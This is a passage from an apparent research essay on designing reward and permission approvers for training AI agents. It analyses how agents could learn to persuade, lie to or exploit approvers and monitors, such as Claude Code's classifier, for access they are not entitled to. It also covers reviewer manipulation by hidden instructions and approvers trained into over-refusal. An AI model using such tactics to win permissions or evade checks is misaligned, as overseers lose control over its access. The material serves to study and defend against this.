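If the rules miss 10% of entitled cases in this way, the expected reward in those cases falls from 0.90 to 0.10, and the average over all entitled episodes falls from 0.90 to 0.82. That is still higher than the 0.74 that a plain request earned from the simulated manager, who turned down a fifth of entitled requests. By this measure, the rules would do worse than the manager only if they missed more than 20% of entitled cases.

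Some policies do much worse than that. In a simulated Slack workplace, Yu and colleagues' rules mostly restricted the agent to people, channels and web addresses that the user had named. The rules cut the success rate of attacks from 70.5% to zero, but they also cut success on ordinary tasks from 90.5% to 14.3%, because many of those tasks required the agent to find the right recipient by reading. In a simulated travel service, where fewer tasks required this, similar rules lowered ordinary-task success by only five percentage points. An agent trained under the Slack rules would have few successes to learn from.

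*Before the Tool Call* allows a third decision besides granting and refusing: passing the case to someone else. If the billing program passed the uncovered 10% to the simulated manager, plain requests would recover most of the lost reward, shrinking the loss from 0.08 to 0.016. But persuasion would earn reward again in those cases. If the agent could make any request look unusual, for example by leaving a field blank, it could send every request to the manager and restore the full gain of 0.20 in unentitled episodes. The program should therefore refuse incomplete forms.

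Developers of training environments choose the tasks, so they have the easier option of leaving out cases that the rules don't cover. The agent then gets no practice with those cases, although a deployed agent is most likely to need a person's judgment in unusual cases.

### Learning to explain a request

Another objection is that an agent trained on forms may never learn to explain a request to a person. In deployment, people will decide many requests, and they need to know what the agent wants to do and why.

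Developers can keep the conversation but move the decision outside it. In the LOGIGEN travel example, a language model plays a company director who asks about the options, adds a hotel as an afterthought and wants to hear at the end that everything complies with the rules, but the database alone determines the reward. A simulated manager could likewise ask why the slow form won't do or whether a backup exists, while a program makes the decision.

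This gives the agent practice at explaining but no incentive to do it well, because a clear explanation earns no more than a muddled one if the manager's reaction can't affect the decision. Developers would have to reward explanation separately, preferably for its accuracy. The environments in *TRACE* (2026) do something similar for results, rewarding the agent only if the database is correct and the agent tells the user the correct outcome. A program could also check a request message against the records to confirm that it gives the agent's department, the job and any known risk. This check would have caught the message in the billing example that describes the damage at length but never mentions the department. However, Zhao and colleagues found that such requirements can interfere with learning the tools.

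A deployed system could also rely less on the agent's explanations. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, propose that when a request needs a person's decision, the system that issues permissions should write the explanation from facts it already holds, such as the task and the access requested. They distrust the agent's account because hidden instructions in a document could control the agent. The proposal is untested, and the explanation would omit any information that only the agent has, such as why the form rejected a correction.

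## Approvers that see the agent's actions but not its arguments

Fixed rules have no answer for the agent on loan to the billing team, whose only proof is a note from the head of finance. A language model could read the note and decide sensibly, but a language model that also reads the agent's pleading may give way to it. Developers can instead let a model judge the request without showing it anything the agent has written to make its case:

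g(user's instructions, proposed action) → probability of a grant

The proposed action is the exact tool call, such as a request for write access to the billing database under a certain job number. If the agent makes the same call with a plain argument or a persuasive one, this approver receives the same input, so persuasion earns no extra reward, as with fixed rules. But the approver still has to interpret the user's instructions and can misread them.

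### Claude Code auto mode

The best-documented approver of this kind is the classifier in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or changes files. Users approve 93% of these requests and over time stop paying close attention, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. In auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, the classifier, a second model, decides instead.

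The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. Most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, go to the classifier before they run. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The software removes the agent's messages, the descriptions the agent attached to its tool calls, and the tools' results.

Suppose a user writes "clean up old branches", and the agent tries to delete branches from a shared server. The classifier gets the user's sentence and the delete command, but not the agent's explanation of why the deletion is fine. It is instructed to treat whatever the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. It should block the command, because the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

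Anthropic removed the agent's messages from the classifier's input so that the agent could not talk it into a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had already implicitly approved the action. It also removed the tool results so that any attacker's instructions in a file or web page could not influence the classifier.

### Comparing what the approver reads

Anthropic also varied how much text the classifier received. The classifier did worse on a set of overeager actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user would have approved, when it was also given the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest dangerous actions when it was given only the tool calls, but it then blocked things that users had plainly asked for, because their requests were missing from its input.

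This supports the design but doesn't prove that persuasion caused the drop. Anthropic added the messages and the tool results together and gave no figures for the comparison. It suggests that a shorter transcript is easier to read and leaves less room for the agent's framing.

*Gaming the Judge* (2026) isolates the effect of the agent's words. The researchers had a model rewrite the agents' reasoning in 800 records of attempted web tasks, leaving the actions and screenshots unchanged. Other models then judged whether each attempt had succeeded. GPT-4o and one other judge accepted 20 to 30 percentage points more of the failed attempts when the reasoning contained false claims of progress. A more confident tone alone typically added 5 to 10 points. Warning the judges not to trust the reasoning helped only partly, cutting the increase for GPT-4o from 27 points to 18. These judges scored finished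 attempts, so they were closer to overseers than approvers, but an approver that reads an agent's reasoning faces the same problem.

When the researchers removed the reasoning altogether, the judges recognised fewer of the real successes, by up to 13 points, probably because the actions were harder to interpret without an explanation.

OpenAI chose differently for its programming agent, Codex. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer reads the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, the tool calls and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of requests from OpenAI's own use and denied 90.3% of synthetic overeager actions. In some cases, testers could mislead it into approving commands. Anthropic measured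 its classifier on different actions, so comparing the two sets of figures doesn't show which choice of inputs is better.

### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 tool calls from its employees' ordinary work, and the classifier blocked 0.4% of the benign ones. It let through 17% of 52 real overeager actions that employees had refused or someone had flagged afterwards. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. The classifier also missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders.

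These rates depend on how strict the classifier is set to be. It first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to block when in doubt. Used alone, this fast filter blocked 8.5% of the benign calls and missed 6.6% of the overeager actions. If the filter flags an action, the model reviews it again with step-by-step reasoning. This second review allows most of the benign calls that the filter blocked, but it also lets more of the dangerous ones through.

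In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent to that particular action. For example, a user had asked the agent to clean up a pull request (a proposed set of code changes), and the classifier counted this as permission to overwrite the code's shared history. In the billing example, a user from another department might write "do whatever it takes to fix these charges". This shows that the user wants the repair, but the user has no authority to grant write access.

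Removing the agent's prose can't fix this error, because the misleading evidence is in the user's own words, which the approver needs, as the test with tool calls alone showed. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits. The current documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, sets a strict standard for approvals: the user must name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as which branch to overwrite, and the approval normally covers one action. The documentation gives no error rate for this standard.

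Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) describes a study in which 1,053 paid testers each met one plainly dangerous command among their permission requests. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89% of them. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. These commands were easier to recognise than a helpful action that goes slightly too far, so the 89% block rate does not replace the earlier 17% miss rate.

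Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 2.4% of the auto mode sessions and 6.3% of the manually approved ones. But users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

### Facts that disappear with the prose

Hiding an agent's messages and tool results from the classifier removes true information as well as arguments. If the agent tries to cancel "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the classifier can't determine whether the agent found it in a list of the user's jobs or made it up. Anthropic accepts this limitation in exchange for protection against planted instructions.

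An approver with this restricted view makes more errors when permission depends on details of the environment. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 ambiguous requests, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and placed jobs the agent was allowed to cancel beside similar ones it was not. Of the 160 actions that reached the classifier, it let through 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these rates don't contradict Anthropic's, because their test targets unclear cases on purpose. They also point out that the classifier can't check who owns a job without knowing the state of the environment, which its restricted input largely leaves out.

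Showing the approver more of the conversation is a poor substitute for such facts. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built 102 tasks in which a user asks the agent to run a tool that, unknown to the user, deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task had a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool. The researchers then gave the same approver different inputs.

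| What the approver read | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Command alone | 44.1% | 52.0% |
| Full dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Command and its observed effects | 1.0% | 0% |
| Full dialogue and observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Their system observes the command's effects by saving a snapshot of the workspace and running the command with the network switched off. It then gives the approver a short report of changed files, attempted connections and reads of passwords or keys, and restores the snapshot if the approver refuses. Given this report, the approver did slightly better when it did not also see the dialogue. The difference is only about seven tasks, and the test favours a short input because no user wanted the protected files destroyed, so the approver hardly needed to know the request.

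The important distinction is therefore who supplies the information. Anthropic has since given its classifier more facts from outside the agent's account, such as whether a code repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. After these additions and some new data-handling rules, the classifier's miss rate on synthetic attacks by the testing company Apollo Research fell from 12% to 7%. Sometimes the agent can put the missing fact into the action itself. If a delete command abbreviates its target in a way the classifier can't resolve, the classifier blocks the command until the agent writes out the full path or the user names the target.

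Write access has no effects to observe until the agent uses it. In the billing example, the environment would therefore have to attach the relevant records to the access request, including the agent's department and the note from the head of finance. The approver could then handle the loan that the fixed rules missed without relying on the agent to describe it.

### Training against a restricted approver

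The evidence on auto mode comes from deployment and from tests of fully trained agents, which earned no reward in those tests for getting an action approved. In training, the approver's decisions, including the wrong ones, would change the agent's policy. The published error rates can illustrate the effect in the billing example, although approving a programming command is a different task from granting database access.

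| Approver | Unentitled requests granted | Entitled requests refused | Expected reward, unentitled request | Expected reward, entitled request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original manager, persuasive request | 60% | 5% | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Restricted approver, Claude Code's first published rates | 17% | 0.4% | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| Restricted approver, fast filter alone | 6.6% | 8.5% | 0.53 | 0.83 |
| Restricted approver, rates on ambiguous requests | 70.3% | 31.9% | 0.78 | 0.64 |

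Persuasive prose earns nothing extra from any of the restricted approvers. But at the error rates from the ambiguous requests, any request for access the agent should not have earns 0.28 more than making no request, so training would teach the agent to make such requests. Developers might prefer to train with the stricter fast filter, since a wrong refusal in training interrupts no real user. With that filter, requests for access the agent is entitled to would still earn 0.73 more than making no request, while unentitled requests would earn only 0.03 more.

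An average error rate can also hide much higher rates on some kinds of request. Suppose the approver grants 17% of the requests it should refuse, but 60% of those that fit a certain pattern. An agent that learned to produce the pattern would raise its expected reward from 0.57 to 0.74, as much as persuasion earned from the original manager. The misses by Anthropic's approver cluster around remarks by the user that resemble consent. A trained agent could learn to overreach mainly after such remarks, much as the chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to target the gameable users.

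The agent would have less room to learn such patterns than to learn persuasion, because it can word a plea in many ways, but a tool call is only useful if it opens the right database. Limiting retries would give the agent fewer chances to find what gets approved. Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, and a training environment could end the episode at a similar point.

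No published training run appears to use a permission approver that sees the agent's actions but not its arguments. The closest example uses a judge that assigns reward. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports training a language model against a judge that compared its answers without seeing its reasoning. The developers used the model from step 20 of training to limit drift, although another version scored higher with the judge. Hiding the reasoning evidently did not remove their concern about training too long against one judge. However, the judge still saw the answers, and it did not grant permissions.

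The design also depends on keeping the user's words separate from the agent's. When Claude Code hands part of a task to a helper agent, it writes the helper's instructions, and the classifier that checks the helper receives them as if they came from a user. Anthropic therefore has the classifier review the task before the handover, when it can still compare the task with the real user's request. In training, the agent may persuade a simulated user, which would weaken this design as it would weaken fixed rules that accept the simulated user's confirmations. Developers can avoid this by showing the approver only instructions they wrote before the episode began.

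Other systems can still read the prose that the approver ignores. Anthropic describes its classifier as complementary to monitoring the agent's reasoning, because a monitor may notice a bad intention behind a harmless-looking action, and the classifier may block a harmful action even when the reasoning behind it looks innocent. In training, this approver would not reward the agent for making its reasoning more misleading, which should help keep that reasoning useful to a monitor.

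## Making the simulated approver harder to persuade

Fixed rules and restricted approvers stop persuasion by ignoring the agent's arguments, including any true information in them. Developers can instead let the approver read the whole conversation and train it to resist pressure. In the billing example, this means lowering p1, the grant rate for persuasive unentitled requests, from 60% towards the 10% for plain ones. The agent still practises explaining itself to an approver whose decision depends on the explanation. But this design only makes persuasion work less often, and doesn't guarantee that it earns no reward.

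Language models already resist many familiar appeals. *CriticaLLM* (2026) tested models that judge whether the rules of a role-playing game permit a player's action, such as opening a chest from two tiles away. It used eleven kinds of persuasive wording, including begging, jokes and claims that other games allow the move. It ran ten prompts of each kind 20 times, and the models usually refused.

Nobody had optimised those prompts against the judges, though, and optimisation makes a large difference. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, attacked three leading reward models, which score answers during training. An attack succeeded if the reward model preferred an answer that people judged to be worse. Swapping words for synonyms succeeded 13% to 20% of the time, while a model trained by reinforcement learning to find attacks succeeded 79% to 100%.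 An agent in training also learns from the appeals that earn reward, so a list of familiar appeals tests its approver poorly.

### The adversarial loop

Developers can train the approver against a learning opponent before the agent ever meets it:

1. Write episodes whose facts settle whether each request is entitled, with plenty of both kinds.
2. Train or prompt a separate model, the persuader, to win grants for unentitled requests from the current approver.
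3. Collect the unentitled requests that won grants and label them "refuse".
4. Collect entitled requests, including forceful ones and ones the approver wrongly refused, and label them "grant".
5. Retrain the approver on both sets, together with those from earlier rounds.
6. Return to step 2 with the new approver. When the persuader rarely succeeds, freeze the approver and start training the agent.

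No published project appears to have run this loop on an approver that grants permissions, but researchers have run closely related loops on models that score text.

Xin, Weng and colleagues (2026), in *SafeReview*, hardened a model that reviews scientific papers against instructions hidden in the papers. Such instructions can be very effective. On 100 papers, sentences telling the reviewer to ignore weaknesses raised the average rating from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking from 4.2 to 8.5 out of 10, though DeepSeek-R1's rose only from 6.7 to 7.3. In each round of the loop, an attacker model writes eight different insertions for a paper, and GRPO rewards each one for the change it causes:

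attack reward = rating with the insertion − rating without it

The reviewer then trains on the attacked papers with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely and a rejected text less likely. The preferred text is its review of the clean paper, and the rejected text is its review of the attacked version.

An approver could learn in the same way to decide a persuasive request as it decided the plain request with the same facts. This needs no labels and would push p1 towards p0 in both entitled and unentitled episodes. But it would also preserve the approver's mistakes on plain requests, so the billing manager would still grant 10% of the unentitled ones and refuse 20% of the entitled ones.

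The hardened reviewer accepted fewer manipulated papers than the original, even when the attackers had trained against it. Xin and colleagues also trained a reviewer on a single fixed set of attacks, but it did worse because new attacks could target its remaining weaknesses.

Bukharin and colleagues had no rule to tell them which answers were bad, so they used a second reward model as a check:

attack reward = R₁ − λR₂

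R₁ is the score from the reward model being attacked, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is a weight greater than 1. The attacker must also keep R₁ above the average for ordinary answers. It therefore looks for answers that the first model overrates and the second does not. Some of the answers it found were absurd. One reward model gave high scores to answers that just repeated the prompt, another to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and a third to answers without punctuation.

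Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such answers to the training data as bad examples and trained a new reward model from scratch. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. A language model trained with the resulting reward model stayed better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as one trained with an ordinary reward model. The retrained reward model also scored slightly higher than the ordinary one on a standard test of reward models (84.0% against 83.3%).

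Labels are easier to obtain in a simulated company, because the developers wrote the facts and know who is entitled. But if a program can label every request, it can also make every decision, and then persuasion earns no reward. Hardening the approver is worthwhile mainly when developers can label some requests by hand but can't write rules for the rest, as with the note about the agent on loan to the billing team.

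### Learning to say yes

Without step 4, the approver could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, showed how close a model can come to this. They had two small models argue about trivia questions, with instructions to persuade by logic, emotion or credibility, or to be receptive or resistant. They generated several possible replies at each turn and scored each one by how many correct answers it contained or led to. They then trained larger and smaller models to prefer the higher-scoring replies.

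Some versions trained only on examples of resisting a wrong answer, some only on examples of accepting a right one, and some on equal numbers of both. The test was half attempts to talk the model out of a correct answer and half attempts to correct a wrong one. The results for Meta's Llama-3.1-70B were:

| Training | Kept a correct answer | Accepted a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
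| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Both | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Resistance training alone almost eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections. It also didn't improve resistance on average, although it did for two smaller models. This difference may be because the 70-billion-parameter model learned in some runs to refuse to answer questions at all. The balanced version was better at both resisting persuasion and accepting corrections.

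The billing manager grants 80% of plain requests for things the requester is entitled to. If resistance training cut that rate by the same proportion, it would fall to about 18%. The expected reward for making such a request would drop from 0.74 to 0.24, only 0.14 more than for staying silent.

Milder over-refusal can leave the incentive to persuade almost unchanged. Suppose hardening cuts p1 in unentitled episodes to 15% but also makes the manager warier of entitled requests, so that it grants 50% of plain ones, down from 80%, and 85% of persuasive ones, down from 95%. The gain from persuasion in entitled episodes rises from 0.12 to 0.28, because there are now more refusals that a good argument can reverse. With equal numbers of both kinds of episode, the average gain is 0.15, compared with 0.16 before hardening. Developers therefore have to measure the gap between plain and persuasive requests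 in both kinds of episode, since the incentive to argue can remain strong even when the manager grants few unentitled requests.

Step 4 also needs its own search for mistakes. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) describes a way to find both good answers that a reward model scores low and bad answers that it scores high. To find the first kind, the method takes a model that writes good answers and steers its word choices towards low reward. To find the second, it takes a model trained on reversed preferences and steers it towards high reward. For an approver, the first search would look for honest requests that deserve approval but are worded in ways that make the approver less likely to grant it.

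Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also studied what made a balanced 8-billion-parameter model change its answer. The best predictors were the probabilities the model assigned to the old and new answers. How confident each side sounded had no significant effect, which is encouraging because much pressure consists of sounding sure. But the model had learned many trivia answers in its original training and could compare a claim with them. A simulated manager has no such stored answer for which department an agent works for, so a plausible lie about that could still succeed.

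### How predictability helps the agent

The agent can also benefit from a simulator's quirks without making anything that looks like an argument. Simulator hacking is behaviour that works on the training simulator but fails with other users. In the LOGIGEN project, Zeng and colleagues tested whether a more predictable simulator makes simulator hacking worse.

The researchers varied the simulator's temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. At 0.1 it nearly always picks the most likely word, while at 1.0 it samples words according to their learned probabilities. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on part of their data, without first training it to imitate successful conversations. DeepSeek-V3.2 played the user, at a temperature of 0.1 in one condition and 1.0 in the other. They then tested the agents at different points in training with the same simulator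 and with OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which was not used in training.

The agent trained with the low-temperature simulator earned more reward during training and improved faster. When GPT-4.1 played the user, its score on the retail tasks peaked around step 600 to 700 and then fell sharply, which did not happen with DeepSeek-V3.2. The agent trained with the higher-temperature simulator had stable or improving scores with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other agent.

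Zeng and colleagues concluded that the first agent had learned phrasings that drew hints or favourable replies from one simulator. They inferred this from the scores, but other kinds of overfitting could produce the same curves. Database triggers controlled what LOGIGEN's agents could do, so the agent can't have gained forbidden permissions by persuading the simulator. The result still shows that reward can rise while performance with other users falls.

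Temperature affects persuasion more directly if the approver's decision comes down to a choice between two words, such as "yes" and "no". The temperature T then divides the log-odds of a grant:

log-odds at temperature T = log-odds at temperature 1 ÷ T

Suppose the billing manager's original grant rates apply at temperature 1, and every persuasive request has a 60% chance of being granted. At a temperature of 0.1, the manager would grant 98% of the persuasive unentitled requests and almost none of the plain ones. The gain from persuasion would nearly double, from 0.20 to 0.39. But if hardening had already cut every persuasive request's chance to 15%, the low temperature would cut it almost to zero. Persuasion would then earn almost nothing until the agent found a wording with a better than even chance at temperature 1, which would work nearly every time at 0.1.

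### Different models and personas

Zeng and colleagues suggest going further by building simulators on several different models, with varied personas and imperfect users who sometimes interrupt. Using several models should help against quirks specific to one of them. The attacks that Bukharin and colleagues found on one NVIDIA reward model did not work on the other, and those found on the third model, from another company, carried over only weakly.

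Ordinary persuasive skill carries over to new approvers much better than gibberish or lucky phrasings do. Liu and colleagues trained a persuader to ask about a listener's concerns and then push for commitment, and it also succeeded with models it had never practised on. Using varied approvers would therefore remove gibberish and lucky phrasings more reliably than it would remove ordinary persuasion.

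If some personas are more lenient than others, the model can learn to target the lenient ones, as models did with the gameable users in Williams and colleagues' experiments. Developers should therefore vary the personas' mood, knowledge and manner of speaking, but work separately on making each one harder to persuade.

Making simulated users generally more difficult is no substitute for making them harder to persuade, since they may withhold information the agent needs and still be just as easy to persuade. Bao and colleagues weakened users by replacing random sentences of their replies with a marker for inaudible speech. On retail tasks with a 4-billion-parameter model, agents trained with these users did worse than agents trained with clear ones in 22 of 24 comparisons, and scored 7.2 points lower on average over all 24.

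A larger simulator doesn't provide a stable standard either. In an exploratory comparison, Bao and colleagues trained agents with either OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b or the larger gpt-oss-120b as the simulated user. After four passes through the data, each agent did better with the simulator it had trained with, but after eight passes, each did better with the other simulator.

### Matching real people

Another way to make the simulator less gullible is to train it to respond as people do. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, found that models merely prompted to play users often accepted wrong answers or revealed the right one too early. They derived a limit on how far an inaccurate simulator can mislead training:

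difference in expected reward ≤ R × sum over turns i of (H − i) × δᵢ

Here H is the number of turns, which are numbered from 0, and R is the largest possible reward per turn. The error δᵢ measures how much the simulator's replies at turn i differ from a real user's. An early error counts for more because it changes every later turn. If the error is the same at each turn, the limit is R × δ × H(H + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length. With outcome reward, only the last turn earns reward, so the same reasoning gives a smaller limit of R times the sum of the errors, which grows in proportion to length.

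The limit holds for a fixed agent, and the errors are those in that agent's conversations. Training changes the agent and steers it towards conversations where the simulator is more generous than a person would be. So a simulator that is accurate on ordinary requests may still be badly wrong about those the agent learns to make.

Wang and colleagues tested calibration on two tasks, with a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model as the agent and a Qwen model as the simulated user. They either only prompted the Qwen model to play the user or first calibrated it by training it to imitate recorded users. On mathematics, the agent's accuracy was 89.3% with the prompted simulator and 91.5% with the calibrated one, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On document editing, scored by similarity to the target text, the untrained agent got 32.2. Training with the prompted simulator lowered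 this to 26.1, and training with the calibrated one raised it to 34.6. But the recorded "users" were a larger Qwen model that knew the right answers. The experiment therefore supports training a simulator to imitate a better simulator, but it doesn't measure how much imitating people would help.

*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback*, from Google Research and Georgia Tech, trained simulators on about 130,000 logs of people talking to ChatGPT. For each turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had inferred what the user thought of the last reply, and the simulator learned to produce such a hidden assessment before responding. At every model size, the trained simulators wrote more like people than prompted ones did. Training was less consistent in improving how well they objected when the real users had objected. On a 0-to-100 measure of this, it raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from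 57.3 to 69.3, but a 27-billion-parameter model scored 72.4 when prompted and 69.9 when trained.

Training a simulator can also bring back reward hacking. In *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewarded a simulator when a judge model mistook its reply for the real user's. The judge scored each pair of replies from 1 to 7. In early trials, the simulator learned to seem more human to the judge than the real user did, so the researchers stopped increasing the reward at a score of 5. In the final test, people comparing chat replies picked the simulator's over the real user's 57% of the time.

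Even a perfectly realistic approver might be too lenient. The testers in Anthropic's study of Claude Code refused only 13.6% of plainly dangerous commands. A billing manager calibrated to those testers would grant about 86% of requests for access the agent should not have, even without persuasion. Making such a request would earn 0.85, while staying silent would earn 0.50. Persuasion could add at most another 0.05, because few requests would be refused in the first place. The agent would therefore learn to ask for access it should not have, even if it learned little about arguing. A simulated approver needs to talk and ask questions like a real person but make better decisions than people do.

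### The incentive that remains

Suppose hardening cuts the billing manager's grant rate for persuasive unentitled requests from 60% to 15%, while the rate for plain ones stays at 10%. In unentitled episodes, a persuasive request then earns 0.56, a plain one 0.54 and silence 0.50. The gain from persuading rather than asking plainly falls from 0.20 to 0.02.

Detecting a gain one-tenth the size takes about a hundred times as many attempts. If half the requests are plain and half persuasive, the original gain would be two standard errors above zero after roughly 100 attempts, and the remaining gain after about 10,000. That is a substantial obstacle, but the MUA-RL training run had 33,000 conversations. If a third of the conversations in a run that size were such requests, the remaining gain could still influence what the agent learned.

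The average grant rate can also hide a much larger gain. Suppose nine out of ten persuasive messages now do no better than a plain request, while one in ten uses a wording that still succeeds 60% of the time. The average is 15%, as before, but the successful wording earns 0.74, so training makes it more frequent. Once the agent uses it every time, p1 is back at 60% and the full original gain returns. The result of a long training run therefore depends on the best wording the agent can find, which the average success rate of a persuader's messages does not reveal.

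Such wording may still exist when the loop ends. Bukharin and colleagues' attack stopped working after two rounds, which showed only that this attacker could no longer find flaws in this way. Their method also misses any flaw that both reward models share. Adding many more examples made the trained language models worse, and the researchers suspect that the examples were too similar to one another. If a persuader keeps finding variations on the same plea, the approver would remain vulnerable to other kinds of persuasion, even after thousands of examples. Developers could use several persuaders and reward them for finding new methods, but the agent would still have a whole training run to search for anything they missed.

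Hardening may also change the kind of persuasion that survives. When the veto in Williams and colleagues' experiments removed false booking confirmations, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead. Similarly, an agent facing an approver trained to refuse flattery and false urgency could still use selective truths, such as leaving its department out of a request. The loop can deal with this case because the labels depend on the facts, not the tone. If such messages win grants the agent isn't entitled to, retraining should teach the approver to ask which department the agent works for.

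An unentitled agent can then lie by claiming to work for the billing team and copying, word for word, the plain request that an entitled agent would send. An approver that sees only the conversation can't tell the two requests apart, so it has to grant both at the same rate. If it grants 80% of honest entitled requests, the copied request also succeeds 80% of the time and earns 0.82, more than the persuasive request earned before hardening. More training can't fix this, because the same message would be labeled "grant" in some episodes and "refuse" in others. The approver has to check the agent's department in records that the agent can't alter.

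Those records make the approver easier to harden, because it no longer has to judge whether the agent is telling the truth about its department or assigned work. It only has to judge whether the agent's other reasons justify an exception. A moving account of an emergency can still persuade it, but there are fewer facts the agent can invent.

Bukharin and colleagues' two rounds of extra training tripled the total computing time, from 224 to 672 hours on Nvidia A100 chips, and their attacker wrote only one answer per attempt. A persuader that negotiates over several turns would need a whole conversation for each attempt. Developers could reduce the need for a separate persuader by retraining the approver while the agent trains, using new examples of approvals the agent won without being entitled to them. The approver would then respond to the tactics the agent actually uses, but each tactic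 would earn reward until the next retraining.

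## Charging the agent for asking

Even a hardened approver grants some requests that the rules forbid, so an agent that faces no penalty for asking has a reason to try. Developers can leave the approver unchanged and subtract a penalty from the agent's reward for each escalation request. If the penalty is larger than the expected gain from a persuasive request, the agent earns more reward by not making one.

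### Break-even points

With a charge of c per request, an agent that asks once can expect

V0 + p × (V1 − V0) − c,

where p is the chance of a grant, and V1 and V0 are the expected outcome rewards with and without the permission. Staying silent earns V0, so asking pays only if c is below p × (V1 − V0). In the billing example, this limit is 0.04 for a plain unentitled request and 0.24 for a persuasive one. For entitled requests it is 0.64 and 0.76. A charge between 0.24 and 0.64 therefore makes every unentitled request a losing move while plain entitled requests still pay.

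| Expected reward | No charge | Charge of 0.40 | Charge of 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unentitled, no request | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Unentitled, plain request | 0.54 | 0.14 | −0.16 |
| Unentitled, persuasive request | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Entitled, no request | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Entitled, plain request | 0.74 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| Entitled, persuasive request | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.16 |

With a charge of 0.70, a plain request earns less than silence, but a persuasive entitled request still earns more. An agent trained with this charge would learn to ask only when it can try to persuade the approver.

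A wide range of charges would work in the example because the permission matters much more in entitled episodes. If the slow form succeeded only 10% of the time in unentitled episodes too, a persuasive request there would be worth 0.48. If the agent then learned to win 80% of such requests, the value would reach 0.64 and no fixed charge would work. Tasks also differ in how much a permission is worth. If permission would raise an entitled agent's success rate only from 70% to 90%, a plain request would be worth 0.16, and any charge that deters persuasion would also deter this request.

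A lower charge is enough when the manager is harder to persuade. If the manager grants only 15% of persuasive unentitled requests, each request is worth 0.06 on average, so a charge of 0.10 deters them.

### Persuasion in the remaining requests

The charge is the same for plain and persuasive requests, so it doesn't reduce the advantage of persuasion among the requests the agent still makes. In entitled episodes, persuasion adds 0.12 whatever the charge. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward, so if all eight attempts at a task make one request each, the charge cancels out. It affects training only when some attempts make more requests than others.

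The remaining advantage matters most when the agent isn't sure whether it is entitled. With a charge of 0.40, a plain request has a positive expected reward if the agent's chance of being entitled is above 60%, but a persuasive request needs only a chance above 31%. An agent that has learned to plead will therefore ask in many doubtful cases where an agent that asks plainly would not.

*PACT* (2026), a paper on robots that assist people, uses a similar threshold. One version of its robot asks when the estimated probability that it needs to ask exceeds the penalty for asking divided by the penalty for a mistake. When an agent asks for permission, the threshold also depends on how persuasively it can ask.

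### Choosing which requests to charge for

Charging only for refused requests seems fairer, since an entitled agent would rarely pay. But it gives the agent another reason to be convincing. The expected charge is (1 − p) × c, so the reward gain from persuasion becomes

(p1 − p0) × (V1 − V0 + c).

A charge of 0.50 on refusals raises this gain from 0.20 to 0.45 in unentitled episodes. A persuasive request in these episodes still earns more than silence, at 0.54. The charge has to exceed 0.60 to deter such requests, and even a charge of 1 would stop working if the agent learned to win more than 71% of its requests.

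A charge on every request can have a similar effect if the agent may ask again after a refusal. Suppose the manager decides each request afresh and the agent can ask any number of times. An agent that is entitled to access and asks plainly will eventually get it, so without a charge, persuasion would only save time. With a charge of 0.40 per request, the plain asker is charged for 1.25 requests on average and the persuasive one for 1.05, which gives persuasion an advantage of 0.08.

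Another option is to charge only for unnecessary requests. *Beyond Passive Critical Thinking* (2025) does this with requests for information. A language model loses 0.5 for requesting more information when it could already answer the question, and gains 0.5 for requesting information when some is missing, whether or not its final answer is right. A developer with reliable labels could similarly charge only for unentitled requests. Any charge above 0.24 would then work in the billing example, with no upper limit, although persuasion would keep its advantage in the entitled episodes.

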